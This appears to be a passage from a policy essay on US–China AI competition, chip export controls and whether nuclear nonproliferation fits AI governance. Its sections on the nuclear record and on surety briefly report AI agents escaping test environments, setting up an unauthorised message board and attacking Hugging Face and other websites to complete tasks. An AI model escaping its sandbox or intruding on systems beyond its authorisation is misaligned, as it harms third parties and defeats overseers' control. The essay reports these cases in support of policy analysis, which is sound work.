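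Nobody knows how large the gap would be if China had been free to buy chips. The best evidence comes from Chinese companies. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told an interviewer in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency. Companies that want chips have a reason to exaggerate the shortage, but these statements contradict the official Chinese line that the controls are futile, so they deserve some weight.

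The controls have several gaps. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. In a case that Anthropic cites, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. That would buy about 80,000 H100 chips at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, though the servers also contain other expensive parts.

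Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing any. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their leading models in South-East Asian data centres. This is legal because American law covers selling chips but not renting them remotely.

Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to use American models for distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. Three American security agencies made a similar accusation in September 2026. China's commerce ministry called it groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

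Anthropic concludes that closing these routes would widen the American lead. That seems likely, but the same evidence suggests that keeping chips from a small state would be hard. MIRI's draft says it is uncertain whether inspectors could find a hidden site with 1,000 H100s. By the median estimate, the chips smuggled into China in one year would fill 140 such sites. That trade is too small to bring China level with the United States, but its existing dealers could supply a small programme many times over.

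### Whether denial defeats its own purpose

Nvidia argues that China will develop its own chips if it can't buy American ones. Anthropic answers that Beijing was spending heavily on semiconductors years before 2022 and has achieved little in the most advanced chips. Beijing's reluctance to buy the H200 also weakens Nvidia's argument, because it suggests that China now wants independence even when American chips are available. The controls may have caused that preference.

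Chinese self-sufficiency would affect small programmes directly, since China could then sell chips to countries that the United States refused. Huawei has already bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government, and NDTV reports that Washington rushed to make a counter-offer. Anthropic also fears a world full of Huawei data centres, but it blames sales of American chips to China, which would meet China's own needs and free Huawei's chips for export. Anthropic's version is more plausible for now because Huawei's output is small, but Nvidia's may become more plausible as Chinese factories improve.

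A second objection is that a lead of a few months may matter little. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the lead is supposed to cover, how long it would last and how a small advantage in models would become military domination. Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue that a few months could be decisive if AI systems soon design their own successors. Otherwise, China will probably have each new capability soon after the United States, and factories, energy and alliances will matter at least as much as the lead.

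The objection most relevant to small programmes is that a country under embargo makes a poor partner. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps look like aggression to another. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls partly to the belief that whoever builds AGI first wins everything.

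The Cold War gives some reason to think that the United States could restrict China's access to technology and still cooperate with it on non-proliferation. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies restricted sales of computers and other strategic goods to the communist bloc through a committee called CoCom. Washington and Moscow still concluded the NPT and cooperated against South Africa's nuclear test. But the Soviet Union did not need American computers to keep plutonium from small states. With AI, the United States and China would have to deny everyone else the same goods that Washington denies China. China would be helping to enforce a system aimed mainly at itself, and it could reasonably ask for something in return.

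### Amodei's position since September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei proposed slowing the improvement of AI models in three steps. Companies would admit outside evaluators, developers in democracies would agree on common limits, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". He wrote that worldwide pacing would require China's cooperation. This goes beyond his January essay, in which he saw no realistic way to persuade autocracies to stop.

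According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, he proposed four levels of agreement with China, the first a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons and the last a full pause. The first level matters most for small programmes and requires the least trust. McGuire also accepts cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons.

Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei still favoured denial, asking Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chip-making equipment and to act against smuggling and the use of data centres abroad. He wanted the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible". A spokesman for China's foreign ministry replied that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt the global governance of AI, and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

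The New Indian Express sees a tension between asking the United States to slow down and asking it to widen its lead. It cites a model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's outcomes, the leader pauses while the country behind sprints to overtake it. The newspaper says the way to avoid this is for the second country to become more afraid of a catastrophe, and that cutting its chip supply does not achieve this. Amodei argues that the second country can't sprint without chips. The model is therefore a weaker objection to a short pause with effective chip controls than to a long pause with leaky ones.

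Amodei sees no conflict between cooperating with China and restricting exports to it. The third step he described in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) was coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He welcomed the new channel for the two governments to report AI incidents to each other. Anthropic had given the reasoning in May, arguing that talks with China would go best if the United States had a large advantage.

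That reasoning holds for a modest agreement that China has its own reasons to want, such as one on biological weapons, but it is weaker for a general slowdown. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and wants Washington to threaten to throttle trade to obtain a mutual one. The threat works only if China can escape it by agreeing. Controls that the United States intends to keep whatever China does may preserve the American lead, but they give China no reason to sign.

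Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project would try negotiating with China before trying to hold it back. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless. He would then go as slowly as possible without losing, and look for ways to slow China down.

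## The view that nuclear nonproliferation is the wrong model for AI

Supporters of a treaty, mutual deterrence or chip controls disagree about China, but they all want to keep some essential ingredient of AI away from certain states, as governments tried to do with plutonium. Other writers, several of them specialists in nuclear weapons, think this is the wrong plan for AI.

### A general-purpose technology

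Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz, who both study military technology, make the most direct case in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They argue that AI has uses across the whole economy, while nuclear technology has few. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and nuclear technology's most important use in world politics is the bomb. Even armed forces will mostly use AI for things other than weapons, such as helping officers make decisions. AI may make it easier for a country to build weapons of mass destruction, but so would training more physicists, and nobody regulates physics degrees as if they were weapons.

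Like AI, chemistry has many uses, but the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans only one of them and makes states declare plants that handle certain chemicals. The main AI proposals are similarly narrow. MIRI's draft does not restrict small training runs, and Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement covers only chips bought in quantity. The breadth of AI rules out a treaty on AI as a whole, but hardly anyone has proposed one. It also makes a narrower treaty harder to write, because nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous without testing it, whereas a chemist can identify sarin by its structure. North Korea never joined the convention, and Syria went on using chemical weapons after joining.

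Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian at the University of Vienna, questions whether this contrast describes nuclear technology correctly. In an essay for a research centre at RWTH Aachen University, *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, she argues that nuclear technology never came with a hard line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Governments negotiated one, and most proliferation crises, such as the one over Iran's enrichment plants, have been disputes over where it lay. She adds that states adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones available.

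This is a good answer to the claim that governments must wait for the technology to supply a dividing line. But nuclear negotiators could argue about quantities that inspectors can measure, such as kilograms of plutonium and enrichment percentages. The nearest equivalent for AI is the size of a training run, which is a much rougher guide to what a model can do.

### No equivalent of plutonium

Kahn and Horowitz also argue that AI has no excludable input, meaning one that some states can withhold from others. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if outsiders can't get the goods elsewhere. Defenders of compute controls reply that a few companies, above all ASML, TSMC and Nvidia, control the supply of advanced chips.

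Kahn and Horowitz reject that reply. Smugglers already take Nvidia's chips to China, and Chinese companies have strong commercial reasons to learn to make their own. Developers also keep finding ways to do more with less computing power. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, fears that using ever more computing power may stop producing rapid breakthroughs. If he is right, lacking the best chips might not hold anyone back for long.

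But they overstate the contrast between chips and nuclear material. Uranium ore occurs in many countries, and North Korea mines its own. Exporters could withhold only the equipment for turning it into bomb material, and A. Q. Khan's network sold some of that anyway. No step in making a bomb has ever depended on one company as chipmaking depends on ASML. The main weakness of chips as a control point is that the compute needed for a given result keeps falling. Kahn and Horowitz think export controls only give a country some time before its competitors catch up, and Amodei could accept that description.

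Their warning about second-best models is harder to answer. If freely available models a little behind the frontier are good enough for most business, most crime and core military work such as intelligence and logistics, a small state would have little reason to stockpile restricted chips. Controlling the few companies at the frontier would then do little to limit what that state could do.

A further difference is that even a crude bomb changes how other countries treat its owner, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees. This contrast holds well for military AI but less well for models that could be misused. If a model gets slightly better at guiding amateurs through a laboratory procedure, many more people could suddenly be able to carry it out. Kahn and Horowitz also accept that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage all at once, although they call the idea ambiguous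 and unproven.

### Whether the nuclear record deserves its reputation

Kahn and Horowitz think the nuclear regime rested on a unique global consensus that AI lacks. Christopher David LaRoche and Ankit Panda, nuclear specialists at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argue in *The Trouble With the Nuclear-AI Analogy* (*Foreign Affairs*, September 2026) that the comparison makes the regime look more successful than it was.

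Many states gave up their nuclear weapons programmes for reasons that had little to do with international institutions. Sweden and Switzerland found theirs too expensive. Argentina and Brazil changed course after they became democracies and began to cooperate with each other. Others, such as Taiwan, yielded to American pressure, and some, such as Syria, lost their plants to Israeli air strikes. The nonproliferation regime could do little to stop determined states that could withstand the pressure, such as India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea.

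LaRoche and Panda think the absence of nuclear war also owes much to luck. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officers planned an invasion of Cuba without knowing the full extent of the Soviet nuclear forces there. A Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at the US Navy. When an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, the fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear weapons.

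Defenders of the nonproliferation regime can point to Coe and Vaynman, who found that it substantially reduced proliferation. A state's own reasons for forgoing nuclear weapons are also hard to separate from the institutions around it. Argentina and Brazil set up a joint agency in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear plants, which made it safer for each to trust the other. Sweden could more easily decide against paying for a bomb if it expected its neighbours not to build one.

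Even so, the objection weakens the inference from nuclear nonproliferation to AI, because it does not depend on any difference between AI and plutonium. The nonproliferation regime worked best on states that were ambivalent about getting a bomb or had a protector able to pressure them. A hostile small state may fit neither description.

LaRoche and Panda also point out that AI has had no event like Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed that advanced models got out of test environments and reached the internet without permission. The incidents alarmed officials in Washington, but they are remote from most people's lives and have not yet done large-scale damage.

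Röhrlich thinks the usual story about Hiroshima is too simple. Several people who shaped early nuclear policy believed they could not prevent the spread of the bomb, and the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to create. The NPT opened for signature 23 years after the bombing. A shock therefore does not guarantee quick action. Governments may not have 23 years to act on AI, so her account is less comforting than it first sounds.

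### Public release and private owners

States have always kept tight control of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build most AI and want to sell it widely. LaRoche and Panda, quoted by Gibbons, write that the nuclear world has nothing like the public release of "a generally usable, improvable, and potentially transformative capability".

The closest precedent is Atoms for Peace, a programme President Eisenhower announced in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology. Under this and similar schemes, Western countries exported research reactors and published much that had been secret. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Canada then stopped cooperating with India but could not take the reactor back. Röhrlich adds that Eisenhower wanted to make nuclear technology respectable despite its risks and to shape the new world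 order, motives that resemble those of governments promoting AI today.

Nuclear exporters could thus make irreversible mistakes too, but each sale involved only one buyer. Each reactor took years to build and went to a government the seller could identify. The developer of an open-weight model can release it to millions of strangers in a day. LaRoche and Panda are right that this is new, at least in scale and speed.

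Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, draws the opposite lesson from private ownership. *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* points out that the United States forbids companies to build, own or sell nuclear weapons and has gone to war to keep Iran from getting one. Yet it barely regulates AI, which Amodei, who sells it, has compared with weaponizable nuclear material. By Daalder's reasoning, companies are free to release powerful models because governments let them, and governments could stop allowing it. But they could block only future models, and they would need China to do the same, as Mallaby argues for open-weight models.

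### Command, safety and the Manhattan Project

Gibbons compares day-to-day control of the two technologies. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, which already worries many Americans, and the head of an AI company can similarly decide alone to release a model that may later do great harm. But voters elect presidents, Congress can impeach them, and officers can refuse their unlawful orders, whereas AI executives answer mainly to investors. Gibbons therefore wants oversight and regulation that apply to every developer.

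The comparison is loose, because a launch order takes effect within minutes, while a company can usually withdraw a model unless it has published the weights. Her point about accountability is therefore strongest for open-weight releases.

She also borrows the Pentagon's term "surety", which means that nuclear weapons "are safe, secure, and under positive control". Unlike nuclear states, which guard their warheads, AI companies make money by spreading their products quickly. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a supposedly sealed environment set up an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They found a way onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information that would help them finish their task. Gibbons asks what such agents might do if given a malicious task. For now she wants stricter test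 environments, and she thinks governments may also need to delay the release of more capable models and limit AI that improves itself.

Surety was difficult to achieve with nuclear weapons too. In 2007 an American bomber flew six nuclear-armed missiles across the country by mistake, and nobody noticed for about a day and a half. An AI model, unlike a nuclear weapon, might also try to escape. If Gibbons is right that AI surety is much harder, a hostile state might first get a dangerous model from a careless American company.

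The Manhattan Project remains a popular model in Washington. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes a US Department of Energy post: "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN". In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working on one. Gibbons recalls that Einstein came to see signing it as the biggest regret of his life.

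Late in 1944 Allied investigators learned that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, but the work went on. Soviet spies meanwhile copied the American design, which the Soviet Union used for its first test. China's progress in AI, unlike Germany's on the bomb, is plain to see, and supporters of an AI race can fairly cite it as a reason for the United States to keep competing. But a programme built to beat one rival could still produce something that others steal.

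### Smaller powers in a second nuclear age

Paul Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale, is concerned more with what happens when states have both AI and nuclear weapons than with whether the two are alike. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Bracken (2026) expects the next 15 years to be more dangerous whatever policy any country, including the United States, follows. Nuclear weapons now matter to the strategy of second- and third-tier countries as well as the superpowers, and advanced technology is reaching places that used to have little access to it. He also thinks that no technical advantage lasts very long, because others copy it or find a counter.

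If he is right, an agreement between Washington and Beijing would leave much of the danger in place. It might keep a small state from training a frontier model but would not take away its missiles, drones or hackers. His argument is structural, so it does not depend on how dangerous any single AI model is.

The part of Bracken's essay most directly relevant to small nuclear states is about tracking. Aircraft carriers, submarines and many missiles survive by moving or hiding, and until recently nobody could follow them reliably. Bracken compares the new tracking methods to an insurer's phone app, which combines location and other data to measure how a customer drives and can be used to detect whether a teenager has taken the car. An army could combine satellite images, drone footage and data from hacked phones to find a missile launcher in much the same way.

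North Korea puts many of its missiles on mobile launchers. If its leaders thought that American AI could find them all, they might give more commanders the authority to fire or automate part of the launch decision. The great powers' AI would then make a small nuclear state more dangerous, even one without advanced AI of its own. Decoys might fool the tracking, as Fearon would expect, but frightened leaders might take these steps before knowing whether the decoys worked. An agreement that limited only the size of training runs would do little to prevent this, because tracking missiles may not require a frontier model.

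### What the critics would do instead

The critics propose their alternatives for AI in general, so the fairest test here is how well each would work against a small state that wanted to do harm.

Kahn and Horowitz want governments to adapt the bodies that already regulate each sector. Their examples include the US Food and Drug Administration, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the law of the sea. Such bodies set standards that most countries follow because doing so benefits them. This approach would help a lot with ordinary AI products but do very little to restrain a hostile government. North Korea, for example, belongs to the civil aviation organisation but kept firing missiles after the organisation's council condemned it in 2017 for launching them near air routes without warning.

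In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast episode from October 2026, LaRoche and Panda argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. Domestic rules could also help against small states. A government that cannot train a strong model has to buy, download or steal one, so US rules on security and release would close some of its easiest routes. China would need similar rules, and a state with enough chips of its own would still require other measures.

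Confidence-building measures are modest steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other. In November 2024, for instance, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) argue again that AI in the nuclear chain of command offers opportunities as well as risks. Experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists also saw plenty of room for policies to reduce these risks (FAS 2026).

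A similar promise from North Korea would be worth seeking, but it would be hard to check. Hotlines and advance notice of exercises would not stop North Korea from developing AI, but they would probably be more useful than a promise, because they could help in a crisis even if it lied about everything else.

Panda objects to using the nuclear regime as a template for AI, but he thinks the nuclear experience is useful for verification. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), he and James McKeon observe that the main obstacles to checking nuclear agreements have been political, and they advise AI specialists to prepare the technical work before politicians are ready.

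Resilience means limiting the damage when controls fail. An interviewee on the Angry Planet podcast wants as much risk reduction and resilience as possible, with constant adjustment as AI changes. The interviewee thinks that cutting AI off entirely would also be a problem. In a modest example that Gibbons mentions, Anthropic first gave its Mythos 5 model only to trusted users, so that they could fix weaknesses in their software before attackers found them. Faster vaccine production and checks on orders for synthetic DNA would similarly help protect against a biological attack.

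This approach has a great advantage against a hostile state because it doesn't require the state's cooperation or knowledge of what it is doing. But defenders have to fix many systems, while an attacker needs only one that they missed, and poor countries can afford less protection. There is also no obvious way to be resilient against a superintelligence that has escaped its makers.

*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's centre for international security (CISAC), makes a different nuclear comparison that supports resilience. It likens AI to nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests far from the war. AI-made disinformation and polarisation could likewise spread disruption from one system to another. The comparison is meant to discourage the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. It also gives a reason to take small states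 seriously, since climate scientists have modelled severe worldwide effects from a war between India and Pakistan alone.

### Which objections matter most

None of these objections defeats the comparison altogether, though the one about the nuclear record comes closest. The others bear more heavily on some levels of capability than on others:

| Objection | Where it is strongest | What follows if it is right |
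|---|---|---|
| The nuclear regime could not stop determined states | All three levels | Even a close copy of the regime would let some small states through |
| AI has uses everywhere | Military systems, which share most of their technology with civilian ones | A treaty on AI as a whole is impractical |
| The value of AI rises by degrees | Military systems | Inspectors have no equivalent of a first nuclear test to prevent |
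| AI has no excludable input | Misuse models, which need less compute than the frontier | Chip controls delay small states but do not stop them |
| Developers release models and thieves can copy them | Misuse models | One release can undo years of denial |
| Private companies are in charge and their safety is weak | Misuse models and superintelligence | Governments must control their own companies first |
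| AI has had no Hiroshima | Superintelligence, because the first disaster might be the last | Governments may act too late |

The objections about military systems make nonproliferation look unworkable at the level where its failures would matter least. Those about release, theft, private ownership and the lack of a shock show that AI is harder to govern than nuclear weapons, but not that it is less dangerous. A hostile state could exploit all of these weaknesses under sector rules too, although critics sometimes cite them as reasons to replace nonproliferation with standards and sector rules.

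## Whether the US–China race can be settled as parts of the nuclear race were

Critics of nonproliferation focus mostly on what governments are able to control. A deal between the United States and China also depends on what the two governments want, and the Cold War is somewhat encouraging on that point. The United States and the Soviet Union never stopped competing in nuclear weapons, but they settled parts of the competition. In 1963 they agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in 1972 they limited missile launchers and missile defences, and in 1987 they agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km.

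### Whether the term "arms race" fits

In an arms race, rival states build up their weapons unusually fast, each in response to what the other is doing or might do. Britain, for example, ordered eight battleships in 1909 because it feared Germany's shipbuilding programme. The American nuclear stockpile grew from about 300 warheads in 1950 to more than 31,000 in 1967, while the Soviet Union expanded its own.

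Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military AI does not meet this definition. The two countries are rivals, but military spending on AI is too small, at about 1 per cent of the American defence budget by his estimate. The Pentagon's request for 2026 is consistent with that, with $13.4 billion for autonomous systems out of about $1 trillion. Scharre sees instead a competition in adoption, in which civilian companies develop most of the technology and the armed forces that learn to use it well gain the advantage.

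In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. This one private project would average $125 billion a year, more than nine times the Pentagon's request. The spending comes from companies that want to sell a product, and OpenAI's closest rivals are other American companies, though the pace is what one would expect of an arms race. Washington and Moscow could limit missile launchers simply by no longer ordering them, but to slow frontier AI, Washington and Beijing would each have to restrain companies that would race one another even if the other country had no AI industry.

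The term is therefore wrong for military AI, at least so far, and half right for frontier AI. But two states can get stuck in a race without building any weapons if each treats the other's progress as a reason to hurry. Both sides show signs of this. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes Donald Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" and notes that China's latest five-year plan calls for seizing the commanding heights of science and technology.

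### A two-state game

Suppose that each government either restrains its frontier AI or races. If both restrain, each gets 3 points. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. Any race also carries a chance *d* of a disaster, such as losing control of a system, which costs both sides 10 points no matter who caused it. These numbers are invented, but they help to show which beliefs matter. The table gives the average American score, and China's is the mirror image:

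| What happens | No risk of disaster | *d* = 0.2 | *d* = 0.2 with one racer and 0.35 with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only the United States races | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Only China races | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Both race | 1 | −1 | −2.5 |

With no risk of disaster, the United States does better by racing, whatever China does. It gets 4 points instead of 3 if China holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if China races. China can reason in the same way, so both race and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

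When *d* is 0.2, racing alone is worth only 2, so each state would rather restrain if it trusts the other to do the same. This preference switches at *d* = 0.1, where the expected loss of one point cancels the extra point from racing alone. With *d* at 0.2, if the other state races, racing is still the best reply, because a state that restrains alone faces the same risk of disaster and also falls behind. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable.

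Which outcome the two states reach depends on trust. Racing earns a state one extra point whatever its rival does, while restraint avoids the disaster only if the rival restrains itself too. If *p* is the probability that the rival does so, restraint is the better choice when 10*dp* is greater than 1. A government therefore has to be more than 50 per cent confident of its rival's restraint if *d* is 0.2, but only more than 20 per cent confident if *d* is 0.5.

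In the last column, a second racer makes disaster more likely, perhaps because two close competitors skimp on testing. If the second racer raises the chance of disaster by more than 0.1, each country does better by holding back even if the other races. In the table, when China races, the United States gets −2 by holding back and −2.5 by racing too. A government that believed this would stop racing without a treaty.

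A lone racer might also be fairly safe, with *d* below 0.1, while two racers would be much more dangerous. Each state then wants to be the only one racing, but would hold back if it were sure the other would race. This is the game of chicken, and its worst outcome comes when both race because each expects the other to hold back.

### What the different camps believe

The prize for racing alone matters as much as the risk. If the first state to build superintelligence would dominate permanently, racing alone might be worth 8 points instead of 4, and *d* would have to exceed 0.5 before mutual restraint was stable. A worse disaster would lower the threshold. If it subtracted 100 points in the original game, restraint would be stable at a risk of just over 1 per cent.

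The main camps disagree about both quantities:

| Who | Chance of disaster | Lasting advantage for the first mover | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Nearly certain with present methods | None, since the winner dies too | Both should stop, and should make everyone else stop |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Serious | Yes, possibly decisive | Rivals will sabotage a lone racer |
| Amodei | Serious, and worse in a close race | Yes, at least for some years | Democracies should stay ahead and use the lead to be careful |
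| Fearon, Kahn and Horowitz | Not central to their argument | Doubtful | The prize for racing is smaller than it looks |
| The Trump administration | Low enough to manage | Yes | The United States should keep its lead |

At the November 2026 Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good", with some bad elements that need careful management, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). A president who believes this, and that whoever wins AI wins, is close to the first column of the game, where racing is always better. The United States would then offer restraint only if he changed his view of the risk or a successor saw it differently.

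Amodei's January 2026 position resembles a game of chicken, since he wants chip controls to make China the one that falls back. Chinese leaders who accepted his reasoning about close races could want the United States to fall back instead. He later tried to get out of this game by proposing to pace frontier AI development together, though he wants to keep the chip controls in the meantime.

Fearon's doubts about a decisive advantage favour a deal. If racing while the other side holds back is barely better for a country than mutual restraint, a small shared risk is enough to make restraint stable. But the same doubts make a race less frightening, so governments may feel less need for a deal.

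Extinction would take away far more than 10 points, so governments that accepted the 10 per cent estimate cited by Scher and colleagues should prefer mutual restraint. They would still have to decide whether to trust each other. That problem would be smaller under MIRI's estimate, because the extra point for joining a race is worth nothing if the race will almost certainly kill everyone.

The game has only one round, whereas real rivals meet repeatedly. A state that cheats when there is no risk of disaster gains one point once, but it may lose two points in every later round if its rival stops restraining itself. The prospect of those losses can keep two states honest even in a prisoner's dilemma. It probably helped the superpowers, whose arsenals were so large by the 1970s that a few dozen hidden missiles would have changed little. It helps much less if one successful violation could give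 the cheat permanent control, because there would be no later round to punish it in.

### Three inspections or seven

Governments can raise their confidence in a rival by inspecting it, but when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in early 1963, they could not agree on how much inspection they needed. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States asked for seven (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). The Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but the Soviet Union worried about what else the inspectors would see.

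Khrushchev also believed that an American negotiator had told his side that two to four inspections would be enough, but the negotiator denied this. Each figure was, as Daley points out, a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept, and neither came from seismology. The two sides also disagreed about how inspections should work and about the wording of the treaty.

In August 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a partial test ban. It covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. It left out underground tests, which both continued for more than a quarter of a century. The 1972 limits on missile launchers also covered what each side could check from outside, since it could count the other's silos and submarines by satellite. Neither side could see by satellite how many warheads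 were inside each missile, and the number of warheads kept rising.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who explained the NPT as collusion between the superpowers, studied this problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Arming is expensive, so two rivals should prefer an agreement that keeps their relative strength the same at a lower cost. Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals rarely reach one because inspections must reveal enough to prove compliance but not so much that the inspected state becomes less secure. They find this trade-off in Iraq after the 1991 war, among the great powers between the world wars and between the superpowers. These cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries.

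Iraq shows that the fear of spying can be justified. UN inspectors looking for banned weapons visited sites linked to the security services that protected Saddam Hussein, and American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on those services.

In the game, if inspections reveal secrets worth one point to each side, mutual restraint is worth 2 points instead of 3 and is stable only if *d* exceeds 0.2. Inspections make a rival easier to trust, but they also make the deal less attractive.

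Verifying an agreement would probably expose more secrets for AI than it did for missiles. Counting silos by satellite reveals little about how to build a missile. To find out what a data centre is training, an inspector may have to examine the training method, the data or even the weights, which a spy could copy. A third country could also hack a badly protected inspectorate and use what it stole to build the kind of small programme that inspections were meant to prevent.

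### Monitoring without a cap

Daley tests these difficulties on an agreement much weaker than MIRI's proposed ban. In his reference case, the United States and China could train whatever they liked, as long as they declared any training run above a certain size before it began and let the other side monitor it.

The monitoring would work in four steps:

1. National laws would oblige AI companies, cloud providers and the operators of large clusters to keep records of chip use that they could not secretly alter.
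2. A technical secretariat run by both countries would receive only the records that the agreement specified.
3. The secretariat would compare them with chip inventories and other evidence.
4. If something did not fit, it could ask for limited access to the site.

The two governments would also agree beforehand which breaches were serious and what would happen after one. Data centres and their power supplies are easy to see, which helps with verification. Chips might eventually use cryptography to prove how they were used without revealing the details of the training.

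Daley's main claim is that solving one of these problems can make another worse. More access gives inspectors more confidence but exposes more secrets. If the host limits what they see, some doubt remains, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more inspection. Better AI for analysing the records would help inspectors catch more violations, but also work out things they were never supposed to know, which gives the host a reason to share less.

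Even this modest deal has strict conditions. Both sides must expect to keep developing AI, and neither can believe that a small lead will turn into a lasting monopoly. An emergency effort to catch up must also cost more than hiding a project would gain. If a large lead would be decisive, the country behind would welcome the warning, but the leader would have no reason to give it. Daley assumes that a deal is possible and does not try to show it.

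Hendrycks and Khoja think an advantage in AI could be decisive, but they also expect rivals to accept inspections, and these two views are hard to reconcile. They can reply that a leader whose data centres are open to sabotage cannot count on keeping its lead. That reply works only if the leader believes the threat, because a government that thought it could protect its project would have reason to refuse inspections.

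The reference case also leaves out other countries that host chips, which Daley says a real agreement would need to include. Otherwise, an American or Chinese company could train a model in a third country without declaring it.

### The talks since September 2026

The United States and China are still far from such an agreement on AI. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their regular trade negotiations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's udn.

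Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House on 24 September. Their governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to continue the dialogue by November. They also agreed to speed up work on communication between their armed forces in a crisis, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports.

The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The name is misleading because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. China calls the talks the China–US AI Dialogue.

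The closest nuclear precedent for the incident channel is a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once about an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. An AI incident is much harder to define than a nuclear explosion. The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether it would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would answer at each end.

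The channel could still be useful. OpenAI has admitted that its agents broke into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche warns in the same report that if such agents got into important Chinese systems, it is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack. A channel would let the Americans explain, but only if China answered. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

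Lonergan does not count any of this as arms control. The talks put no limits on AI and have no means of verification or enforcement. She compares them with the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which sometimes came shortly before stronger ones. In June 1963 the superpowers agreed to set up a hotline, and about six weeks later they signed the partial test ban. But the Cuban missile crisis had already frightened both governments, and nothing involving AI has yet done the same to the United States and China.

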